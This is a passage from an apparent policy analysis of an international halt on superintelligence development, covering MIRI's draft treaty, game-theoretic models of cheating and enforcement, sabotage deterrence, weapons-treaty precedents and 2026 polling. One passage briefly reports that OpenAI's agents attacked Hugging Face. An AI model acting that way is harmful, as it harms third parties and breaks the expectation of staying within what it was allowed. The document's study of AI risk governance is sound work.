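A ban on publishing research restricts speech, unlike a ban on experiments, which restricts what people do with computers. MIRI's draft includes both bans and would also forbid teaching prohibited methods. American courts rarely let the government block a publication in advance. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It won a temporary order but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the nuclear secrecy rules were constitutional. In 1996 a federal judge ruled in a dispute over encryption that computer code counts as speech. An agreement with China wouldn't make a publishing ban constitutional, because a treaty can't override the US Constitution.

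Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep dangerous AI off ordinary computers. Their argument is good if methods are improving several-fold a year. But if progress without large training runs is closer to the first row of the table, governments would be restricting speech to prevent something that might be thirty years away.

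Defining the forbidden research would also be difficult. A technique called FlashAttention makes models train faster without changing the number of operations they perform, and it's unclear whether developing a similar technique would break the rules in MIRI's draft. If data is the main source of progress, a search company that gets better at filtering out bad web pages might be doing forbidden research by accident. The draft would create an office to answer such questions and decide which restricted research may continue under supervision and which must stop. Nuclear agencies make similar decisions every day, but about a much smaller field. Many AI researchers would probably avoid any research close to what is banned, including some safety work, if a mistake could send them to prison.

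Governments could narrow the ban to ideas that spread easily. *AI 2040* distinguishes between methods that fit in a short paper, such as a new model design, and those that are hard to copy, such as a huge library of practice tasks. A covert project would gain much more from published methods of the first kind.

One *AI 2040* author objected that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. The reader who wanted secrecy replied that plenty of people had understood the danger twenty years ago, and that anyone who still doubted it after seeing AI's progress since was unlikely to be persuaded by more research. Plan A does the opposite and makes companies publish how they train frontier models, which 80,000 Hours says would speed up safety research. Companies would also have less reason to race for new algorithms they couldn't keep secret.

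That reply is too pessimistic about evidence. The public knows how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because outside investigators published a report, and reports like that can influence governments. But the investigators didn't need to explain how to train better agents. A research ban could protect reports of accidents and dangerous behaviour while restricting new training methods, though some findings would fall into both categories.

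Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories and a researcher discovered a very efficient route to superintelligence. Both governments would then know the method, and either could use it in secret. The reader conceded that this would still mean a 95 percent chance of human extinction within three years, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to delay the discovery.

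## Incentives to cheat and means of enforcement

A government that could continue AI development in secret would have to weigh the power it might gain against the risk that its rival would find out and the risk that the project would kill everyone, including its own people. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when cheating would look worthwhile.

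### When secret development pays

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to a halt, and each decides privately whether to keep it or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 0. If one country builds superintelligence first and controls it, that country gains 10 and the other loses 10. If either loses control of it, both lose 100. A lone secret project has a 5 percent chance of losing control. If both cheat, each is equally likely to build superintelligence first, but they cut corners, and the chance of losing control rises to 10 percent. For now, assume neither can detect the other's project. These values are illustrative.

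The first figure in each cell is the American payoff. A lone cheater's expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and its rival's is 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 100 = −14.5. If both cheat, the expected gains from winning and losses from losing cancel out, which leaves each with −10.

| | China keeps the halt | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps the halt | 0 / 0 | −14.5 / 4.5 |
| United States cheats | 4.5 / −14.5 | −10 / −10 |

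The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and end up with a payoff of −10, although they could have had 0 by complying.

Greater fear of superintelligence changes the payoffs in the game. The next table uses the same values and assumes that a race always adds five percentage points to the danger.

| Believed chance that a lone project is fatal | Cheat while the rival keeps the halt | Keep the halt while the rival cheats | Both cheat | Best choice |
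|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | Cheat |
| 20% | −12 | −28 | −25 | Do whatever the rival does |
| 60% | −56 | −64 | −65 | Keep the halt |

Above about 9 percent, a country no longer gains by cheating on a partner that keeps the halt. Above 50 percent, it should keep the halt even if its rival cheats, because a race would only make things worse. Between those figures, each country wants to halt if the other does and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust.

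*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In its example, the United States believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds, and that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance China will build one. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. On these beliefs, building carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and abstaining 20 percent, so the United States should build. If inspections cut the risk from abstaining to 5 percent, it should abstain. The example leaves out what the winner would gain, which makes cooperation look easier than it is.

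*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap in ability between the two countries. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing is most tempting when the countries are nearly level. With a larger gap, the leader may be frightened enough to pause while the country behind sees a chance to overtake it. Doubt about whether anybody can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, since a racer may be taking the risk for nothing. Roussel and colleagues conclude that the room for a moratorium is small but growing, as more people come to see the danger. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

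The outcome in all these models depends on what leaders believe, and the two governments may disagree about the danger. If Washington puts it at 20 percent and Beijing puts it at 1 percent, Beijing would cheat on a halt that it expected Washington to keep. Washington would anticipate this and refuse to halt. Detection and punishment can solve this problem without changing what either government believes about AI.

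### How much detection and punishment compliance takes

Let *q* be the chance that a country gives to its own secret project being fatal. With the values above, undetected cheating is worth

B = 10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 10 − 110q.

Let *d* be the chance that the rival discovers the project in time to stop it, and *F* the penalty that follows. The country keeps the halt if

d × F ≥ (1 − d) × B, or equivalently d ≥ B / (B + F).

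The table shows the smallest chance of detection that would deter cheating.

| Believed chance of a fatal outcome | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 64% | 47% | 31% |
| 5% | 47% | 31% | 18% |
| 8% | 19% | 11% | 6% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Inspectors don't have to be nearly perfect to deter a government that calculates this way. But with a 31 percent chance of detection, a government that cheats anyway, through overconfidence or bad advice, gets away with it 69 percent of the time. That would be acceptable in a trade agreement, but it is poor protection for anyone who thinks that one successful project could end humanity.

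The penalty also has to be believable. If a cheater sees only an even chance that its rival will impose a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 5. The most obvious penalty is for the other country to restart its own development. In the earlier table, a country that puts the danger at 20 percent would carry out that threat, because racing is slightly less bad than standing still, but a country that puts the danger at 60 percent would not. The governments most afraid of AI are therefore the least believable when they threaten to restart, and they need some other way to punish a cheater.

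A pause can become harder to enforce the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. At the start of a pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen frontier. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. As this period shrinks, the leader has less time to respond and must monitor more closely, until monitoring costs more than either country gains from the deal. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the deal to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out a deal from the start. These figures are illustrative and assume that computing power doubles every six months. Limiting chip production, which MIRI's draft allows, would slow or stop the decline in the time the follower needs to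 catch up.

A country could also cheat openly. If both countries keep their data centres running, either can restart training overnight. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the first to leave such a deal may gain little because the other can restart just as fast, so a halt may be less fragile than it seems. The decision to leave depends on whether the extra chance of winning is worth the extra chance of catastrophe.

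### Whether fear removes the temptation

In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, the reader who wanted to dismantle the chip supply chain expected that neither the United States nor China would want a covert project, because both would be afraid of AI. The reader also put the chance that spies would find such a project above 70 percent, and thought somebody would then very likely bomb it. Another participant replied that frightened governments would "just set the treaty capability cap lower, and still defect on it".

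The second argument works if a country can cheat a little. Suppose that the benefits and dangers of AI fall on everyone and depend on the most capable system anywhere, but that having the better system also gives a country power over its rival. Suppose also that the two countries choose the limit that is best for both. A small step past that limit adds as much danger as benefit, so the cheater's net gain is the added power over its rival. Some cheating therefore always benefits the cheater unless somebody punishes it.

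Suppose AI of capability *x* is worth 10x − cx² to each country, where *c* measures the danger, and each unit of lead over the rival is worth 4 more.

| Danger (*c*) | Best common limit | Where a lone cheater would stop | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Doubling the danger halves the limit, and countries would still cheat. But they would gain half as much from cheating, so a smaller penalty or a lower chance of detection is enough to deter them. The participant was right that fear alone won't sustain a halt, though it does make a halt easier to sustain, as the reader said.

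Fear deters cheating more if the danger rises suddenly at an unknown point, because then even a small step might be fatal. However, the limits in MIRI's draft are so low that a government could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit tenfold and reasonably expect to survive.

The reader replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when doing so isn't in their interest. The participant agreed, but counted honour and transparency as reasons to comply that are separate from fear. In this view, fear determines how strict a treaty governments want but not whether they comply with it.

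### Domestic law and chip embargoes

The mildest means of enforcement apply to companies and individuals. Under Article IX of MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, each member would have an agency that tells researchers what they may not do and penalises those who do it. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident. According to the draft, penalties may need to be severe. It suggests that governments might even treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

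Governments enforcing the halt would also use money to discourage cheating. An international centre set up in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. Thousands of AI researchers could lose their jobs in a halt, and a salary might keep more of them out of secret projects than the threat of prison would.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement with tax collection. A government can take tax out of wages before workers receive them, or it can pursue people who haven't paid. For AI, the first approach includes chips that stop working without a valid licence and sellers who check their customers. The second includes fines and seizures. A halt has to depend mainly on the first, since a fine can't make a dangerous model safe. Neither approach does much to stop a government's own secret project, because that government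 controls the police and issues the licences.

Cutting off hardware puts pressure on whole countries. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. *Article I* of an earlier version of the treaty, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would bar non-members from unsupervised ownership of AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence. Members could also offer rewards. Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses.

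An embargo works slowly. If chips last five years on average, as assumed earlier, a country that can't buy new ones still has half its stock after three and a half years. An embargo is also less effective against countries that can make their own chips, such as China. A commenter in the *AI 2040* discussion cited a Reuters report that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced kind of machine, with working chips planned for 2028.

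### Sanctions and the veto

Article XI of the draft deals with accusations between members. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Executive Council finds a breach, it can order extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. Speed is important because a hidden project with 500,000 H100s could complete a frontier-sized training run in about a week, barely longer than the time allowed for an explanation and an inspection.

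A bigger weakness is that the American and Chinese vetoes apply here too, and the text makes no exception for an accused member, so either country could block a finding against itself. Short-notice inspections also need both countries' consent. Once the Council approves one, the country has to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule on paper, because such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

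The Council could still punish smaller countries if both great powers agreed. The draft relies on each country acting on its own to respond to breaches by the great powers.

### Sabotage and military force

Article XII of MIRI's draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that somebody, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must avoid harming civilians where practical, explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat is gone. It may not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or change a government. The Council reviews each action afterwards, and other members promise not to retaliate against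 one that meets the conditions.

The legal basis for an attack is weak. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Countries that never joined will also not have agreed to tolerate an attack.

The drafters answer that governments would act this way whatever the text said, and that clear rules make war less likely. They cite Iran, where a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli project, wrecked many of the nuclear programme's centrifuges around 2010. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, so the attacks damaged the programme but also made it harder to observe. Their other example is Iraq, which American and British aircraft bombed in 1998 after it obstructed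 inspectors.

Iran and Iraq could not respond to an attack with nuclear weapons, but China and the United States could. Nobody attacked North Korea when it was close to having a bomb. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion notes that some Americans seriously argued for a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but it never happened. They expect governments to interfere with each other's AI quietly and deniably instead.

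Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, build a theory of deterrence around such interference and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has strong reasons to sabotage the project, and AI projects are easy to damage. Each country knows this, so neither tries to race ahead. Sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate through open cyberattacks to missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

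MAIM needs no treaty or trust, which makes it easier to start than a halt. But Barnett and Scher point out that it would be delicate, because security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a rival government to see what was happening and break in. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if companies secured their data centres against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat could be a missile strike, with a risk of nuclear escalation.

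Even an honest government might wrongly conclude that a rival was close to superintelligence. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan for mutually vulnerable data centres argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas warnings about superintelligence would come from experts who disagree with one another. The critic adds that a government could attack for an unrelated reason, such as its own economy depending less on AI chips. Both objections also apply to MAIM and Article XII.

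In the payoff model, fear could make this worse, because the beliefs that make a government unlikely to cheat also make it more willing to bomb on suspicion. Suppose a government discovers a rival's project and can destroy it, and nuclear war would be as bad as losing control of superintelligence. If the government puts the danger from a lone project at 5 percent, it should accept up to a 10 percent chance of nuclear war rather than race. At 20 percent danger the limit rises to 25 percent, and at 60 percent it rises to 64 percent. If the government is only half sure that the project exists, these limits fall by half, but they are still frightening.

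Letting the race continue could lead to war too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the three main risks of racing as a conflict that might turn nuclear, losing the race, and losing control of the AI. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under a regime of threatened sabotage and low under a halt, but the low rating seems to assume that countries mostly comply. Still, a halt has an advantage over MAIM, because inspectors and a complaints procedure give a suspicious government something to try before it attacks.

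### What happened under earlier weapons treaties

Almost every country has joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but breaches have had very different consequences.

| Treaty | What it asks of members | How breaches came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | Five countries may keep nuclear weapons, and the others may not build them | Inspections, spies, exiles, and in Iraq a lost war | Sanctions, sabotage and bombing, though North Korea left and built weapons |
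| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Nobody may develop or keep them | Defectors exposed the Soviet programme | Russia admitted it in 1992, and nobody punished it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | Nobody may have them | Investigators confirmed attacks in Syria | Syria lost its vote in the treaty organisation, Western countries bombed some sites, and Russia blocked UN penalties |

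Because AI, like nuclear technology, depends on scarce equipment, inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel rods. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear powers small, but checking declared sites has limits. Inspectors visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s but discovered its large weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which required three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. Article XV of MIRI's draft treaty would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and help the others remove its ability to build superintelligence. A country leaving in order to build superintelligence would have a strong incentive to refuse.

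The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for inspecting private industry. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants around the world, and by 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. The treaty worked partly because chemical weapons had become much less useful to modern armies, so the great powers lost little by giving them up. They would lose much more by halting frontier AI development.

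Biological weapons research is the closest match for AI research, as opposed to AI hardware. A small team can do the work, the same experiments can serve good and bad purposes, and an accident can kill the team's own neighbours. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and talks about adding them collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the proposal. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the programme continued for another decade.

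That history weakens the case that fear would prevent covert projects. Soviet scientists worked with smallpox and plague even though both could have spread to their own country. Soviet leaders may have cheated partly because they assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had ended its own programme in 1969. In the terms of the earlier model, they were in a trust dilemma and had no inspectors to resolve it. However, smallpox wouldn't have killed everyone, and leaders might be more careful if they believed that superintelligence would.

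### Whether enforcement would need a world government

Critics object that only something like a world government could stop every country from developing AI. A halt by only the United States and China wouldn't be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that, without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Somebody would have to make rules for all countries and punish those that broke them.

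The usual reply is that a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. Besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the essential suppliers include South Korean and American memory makers and several Japanese equipment firms. The governments of the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could deny advanced chips to almost anyone. China's claim to Taiwan is a diplomatic problem, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

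An earlier version of MIRI's draft gave much more power to a central authority. The current one leaves most of the monitoring to American and Chinese intelligence agencies. Abecassis, one of its authors, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals against a common threat. Plan A also faces the objection that it would create a global central planner, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies.

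Others think these proposals provide too little authority. The critic of mutually vulnerable data centres complained that Plan A has no way to settle disputes except for two presidents to threaten each other, and doubted that Washington and Beijing could agree on a procedure. One of the plan's authors admitted that the team had deliberately kept the structure loose, but thought it would still be much better than no deal.

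The reply about chips holds only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Better algorithms might eventually make it necessary to monitor ordinary computers in every country, which would be much closer to what the critics fear. Smaller countries may also see little difference between a world government and a coalition that lets two great powers veto its decisions and bomb those who disobey. Many of them have complained for decades about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

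## What the public thinks of a halt

A halt would also need support from voters, at least in the United States, where a new president could abandon the agreement. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and about two thirds support a temporary pause when pollsters ask only about a pause. When pollsters also offer a slowdown, more people choose that than a stop.

### Polls since September 2026

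CBS News' poll *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. The poll came out six days after the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all backed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026 (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, respondents picked which of four options came closest to their view of what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The other 23 percent picked one of the remaining options or gave no answer.

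This is the recent result most relevant to Plan S, because people could choose between a halt and a slowdown. About three people chose a slowdown for every two who chose a halt. Even the 30 percent who chose a halt may not have had anything like Plan S in mind, since a safety evaluation could take months and Plan S would last for years at least.

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. This is one of the more trustworthy polls because AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling instead of relying on volunteers. However, these answers don't show what respondents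 want governments to do about the pace of AI.

In late September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent believed that humans would have little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

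Most of the public was already uneasy about the pace of AI when the companies' leaders said they were too, and the leaders' statements don't seem to have changed many minds. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held this view at 63 percent in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

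### The 70 percent figure

People often say that about 70 percent of Americans favour a pause. At least three polls could be the source, and each pollster asked a different question.

In the oldest poll, from August 2023, 72 percent of voters preferred to slow down the development of AI, according to a memo on AI polling by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026). YouGov ran the poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) gives the sample as 1,001 people. The figure measures support for a slowdown rather than a halt, and it predates much of what people now know about AI.

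Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults in July and August 2025. The question described a temporary pause, proposed by some experts, on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place". Sixty-seven percent were in favour, 16 percent were against and 17 percent weren't sure.

The most recent poll is from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The firm released the results on 9 September 2026, three days before the company leaders' statements. According to Common Dreams, 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Respondents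 had to accept or reject the pause and the ban together, so the result doesn't show how many people support each one separately.

Verasight's poll is the best support for the claim, as long as the claim is about a temporary pause. The pause in Verasight's question would end once Congress passed stronger regulations, which could happen within a year. By contrast, a halt under MIRI's draft agreement could last for decades.

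### Support for a ban and for a treaty

In polls, more people support a conditional ban on superintelligence than a flat one. Bryson Gillette found that 58 percent opposed building it at all. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled.

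The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter and still campaigns on the issue, found that 64 percent of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. This is a demanding condition for ending a pause, and it is close to the purpose of Plan S. Support was only slightly lower than for the pause Verasight asked about. However, 73 percent in the same survey supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37 percent (73 + 64 − 100) supported both. Many people seem to approve of anything that sounds more cautious than the present course, without having a particular policy in mind.

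Plan S depends on a treaty with China, but pollsters have rarely asked about one, and polls about an American pause are a poor guide to how people would view it. Some people who oppose a pause because China would get ahead might support one that China had joined, while some who support a pause might change their minds if it meant letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The Future of Life Institute found that international bodies were among people's top choices to decide how advanced AI develops. This suggests some openness to an agreement, though support for international cooperation often falls once people hear the terms.

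### How the wording changes the answer

The following table compares similar questions and includes two further American polls from 2025. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers a poll by Axios and Harris, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers one by Fox News.

| What differs | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people can choose a slowdown | Data for Progress: 68% support a pause and a ban on superintelligence | Quinnipiac: 30% choose a stop, 47% a slowdown |
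| Whether people can say "not sure" | Pew: 63% too fast, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure | AP-NORC: 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Whether the question mentions China | Axios Harris: 77% want companies to get AI right, even if slower, and 23% want rapid progress | Fox News: about 80% want a careful approach, and 20% want rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China |
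| Whether a ban has a condition | Bryson Gillette: 58% oppose companies building superintelligence | AI Policy Institute: 82% say companies shouldn't build it until they can show control |

These comparisons are rough because the polls had different dates, samples and sponsors. A proper experiment would put two versions of a question to random halves of one sample.

Offering a slowdown as an option seems to affect the results most. When a survey asks only whether people support a pause, those who are worried about AI can express this only by saying yes. Given more options, many of them choose a weaker measure. In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute also had voters choose among policies, and they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. This result is more believable because it is fairly moderate for a group that campaigns on AI risk.

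A "not sure" option hardly changed the share who thought AI was moving too fast. It mostly took answers away from "about right" and "too slow". If the people who weren't sure leaned the same way as everyone else, leaving the option out should have raised "too fast" to about 75 percent, but AP-NORC, which left it out, got 64. Opinion may have shifted in the seven months between the polls, but the comparison gives supporters of a halt little reason to count the undecided as probable allies. Dropping the undecided from Verasight's result would misleadingly raise support for a pause from 67 to 80 percent.

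Mentioning China made almost no difference in the 2025 polls. Similarly, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said this about competing with China. But the Fox question asked respondents to choose between being careful and being fast, and a country can be careful and still stay ahead. The question doesn't test how voters would respond if opponents of a halt told them that China will build superintelligence first and use it against them.

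The 82 percent figure may be high partly because of the question's format. People tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, particularly reasonable-sounding ones, and it's hard to disagree that a company should be able to control what it builds. The AI Policy Institute found even more agreement, 86 percent, for requiring a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems.

Most of these questions also leave out the drawbacks of a halt. Quinnipiac did mention one, and 86 percent still supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". But that drawback is abstract, and people who already want slower development may see it as a benefit. Telling people that a treatment for Alzheimer's disease might arrive ten years later would be a much harder test of support. CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI, and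 opponents of a halt could appeal to that optimism. Support for a halt would probably fall in a real campaign, as support for popular ideas often does once voters have heard the case against them.

Support could also be higher if polls described the halt better. Respondents may think that "stop developing powerful AI systems" means losing ChatGPT, but Plan S would leave existing models running. Pollsters could easily add a sentence explaining this.

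### What people are worried about

People who want slower AI don't necessarily share the fears behind Plan S. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when it asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. A halt would limit both dangers by preventing stronger models, but people could still misuse existing ones.

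People also worry about jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers was about as popular a priority as keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Plan S might not help Theusch much, because companies could keep deploying the AI they have, and specialised systems like those in trucks might be exempt from the research ban. People who supported a halt to save jobs could feel cheated after a few years.

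The same goes for voters who object to data centres near their homes. Plan S would keep those data centres running.

### How much weight voters give to AI

Support for a halt matters less to politicians if voters don't care much about the issue. In open-ended polls about the country's most important problem, very few Americans have named AI, at least up to 2025. That may have changed during 2026, but polls that ask only about AI can't show whether it has, because the question itself prompts people to think about AI.

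Campaign groups have tried to measure the effect on votes more directly. Public Citizen's memo cites a finding that 76 percent of voters, including 71 percent of Republicans, would prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that in January 2026, 55 percent of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19 percent were more excited about its potential. Neither result shows that anyone would change their vote, since a voter can prefer one candidate's position on AI and still choose the opponent because of taxes or abortion.

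Support for caution crosses party lines, but the gap between the parties varies a lot between polls.

| Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 29 May to 1 June: AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute, June: require an off switch | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Data for Progress, September: pause AI and ban superintelligence | 72% | 70% | 63% |
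| AP-NORC, late September: AI is developing too quickly | 76% | not reported | 54% |

The AP-NORC gap of 22 points is by far the largest. President Trump had spoken out against slowing down AI by then, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. The difference could also come from the pollsters' methods, and a single poll doesn't establish a trend. But a halt has to survive changes of government, so if AI does become a partisan issue, that could matter more than a few points of overall support.

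Evidence on age is mixed. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think the pace was about right (28 percent versus 18 percent). Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes to AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years, so young adults may be becoming more concerned than older ones.

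Young adults also use AI a lot, and using it doesn't seem to make people like it more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that more Americans were using AI while their views of it got worse. This doesn't show whether the people who took up AI were the ones whose views worsened, but it weakens the hope, common in the industry, that opposition will fade as people get used to the products.

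Shortly before the November midterms, Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could influence who would control Congress. The Democrats won, but their victory is not good evidence that AI changed votes. In late September, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party. With the parties so close on the issue, AI is unlikely to have decided the election. To find a smaller effect, researchers would need to compare candidates who campaigned on AI with similar candidates who didn't.

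AI did matter in some local contests, mainly through data centres. Common Dreams reports that William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August partly by appealing to fears about data centres. Lawrence also wants a pause on developing AI models. But winning a party primary takes far fewer votes than winning a general election, and someone who votes against a data centre may have no opinion about superintelligence.

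### Opinion outside the United States

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same series of warnings in September 2026. In January 2025, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,344 British adults. Sixty percent supported banning smarter-than-human AI, which is close to Bryson Gillette's American figure.

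Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In a 25-country survey that Pew published in October 2025, half of adults in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The median across all countries was 34 percent, and South Korea's figure was 16 percent.

Chinese respondents are among the most enthusiastic in the world about AI. In an Ipsos survey included in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83 percent of people in China said that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos surveys China online, which tends to leave out poorer and rural people. The question was also about everyday products, and someone who likes a translation app may still fear superintelligence. Even so, Chinese leaders are probably under much less public pressure to halt AI development than American leaders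 are.

### What AI researchers think

The largest survey of AI researchers found them far more divided than the public. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one.

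The survey took place in late 2023, before AI agents could do much research, so it may be a poor guide to what researchers think now. It also shows that experts' answers depend on the wording of the question. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Another group estimated the chance of this happening specifically because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10 percent. The outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so both numbers are rough estimates.

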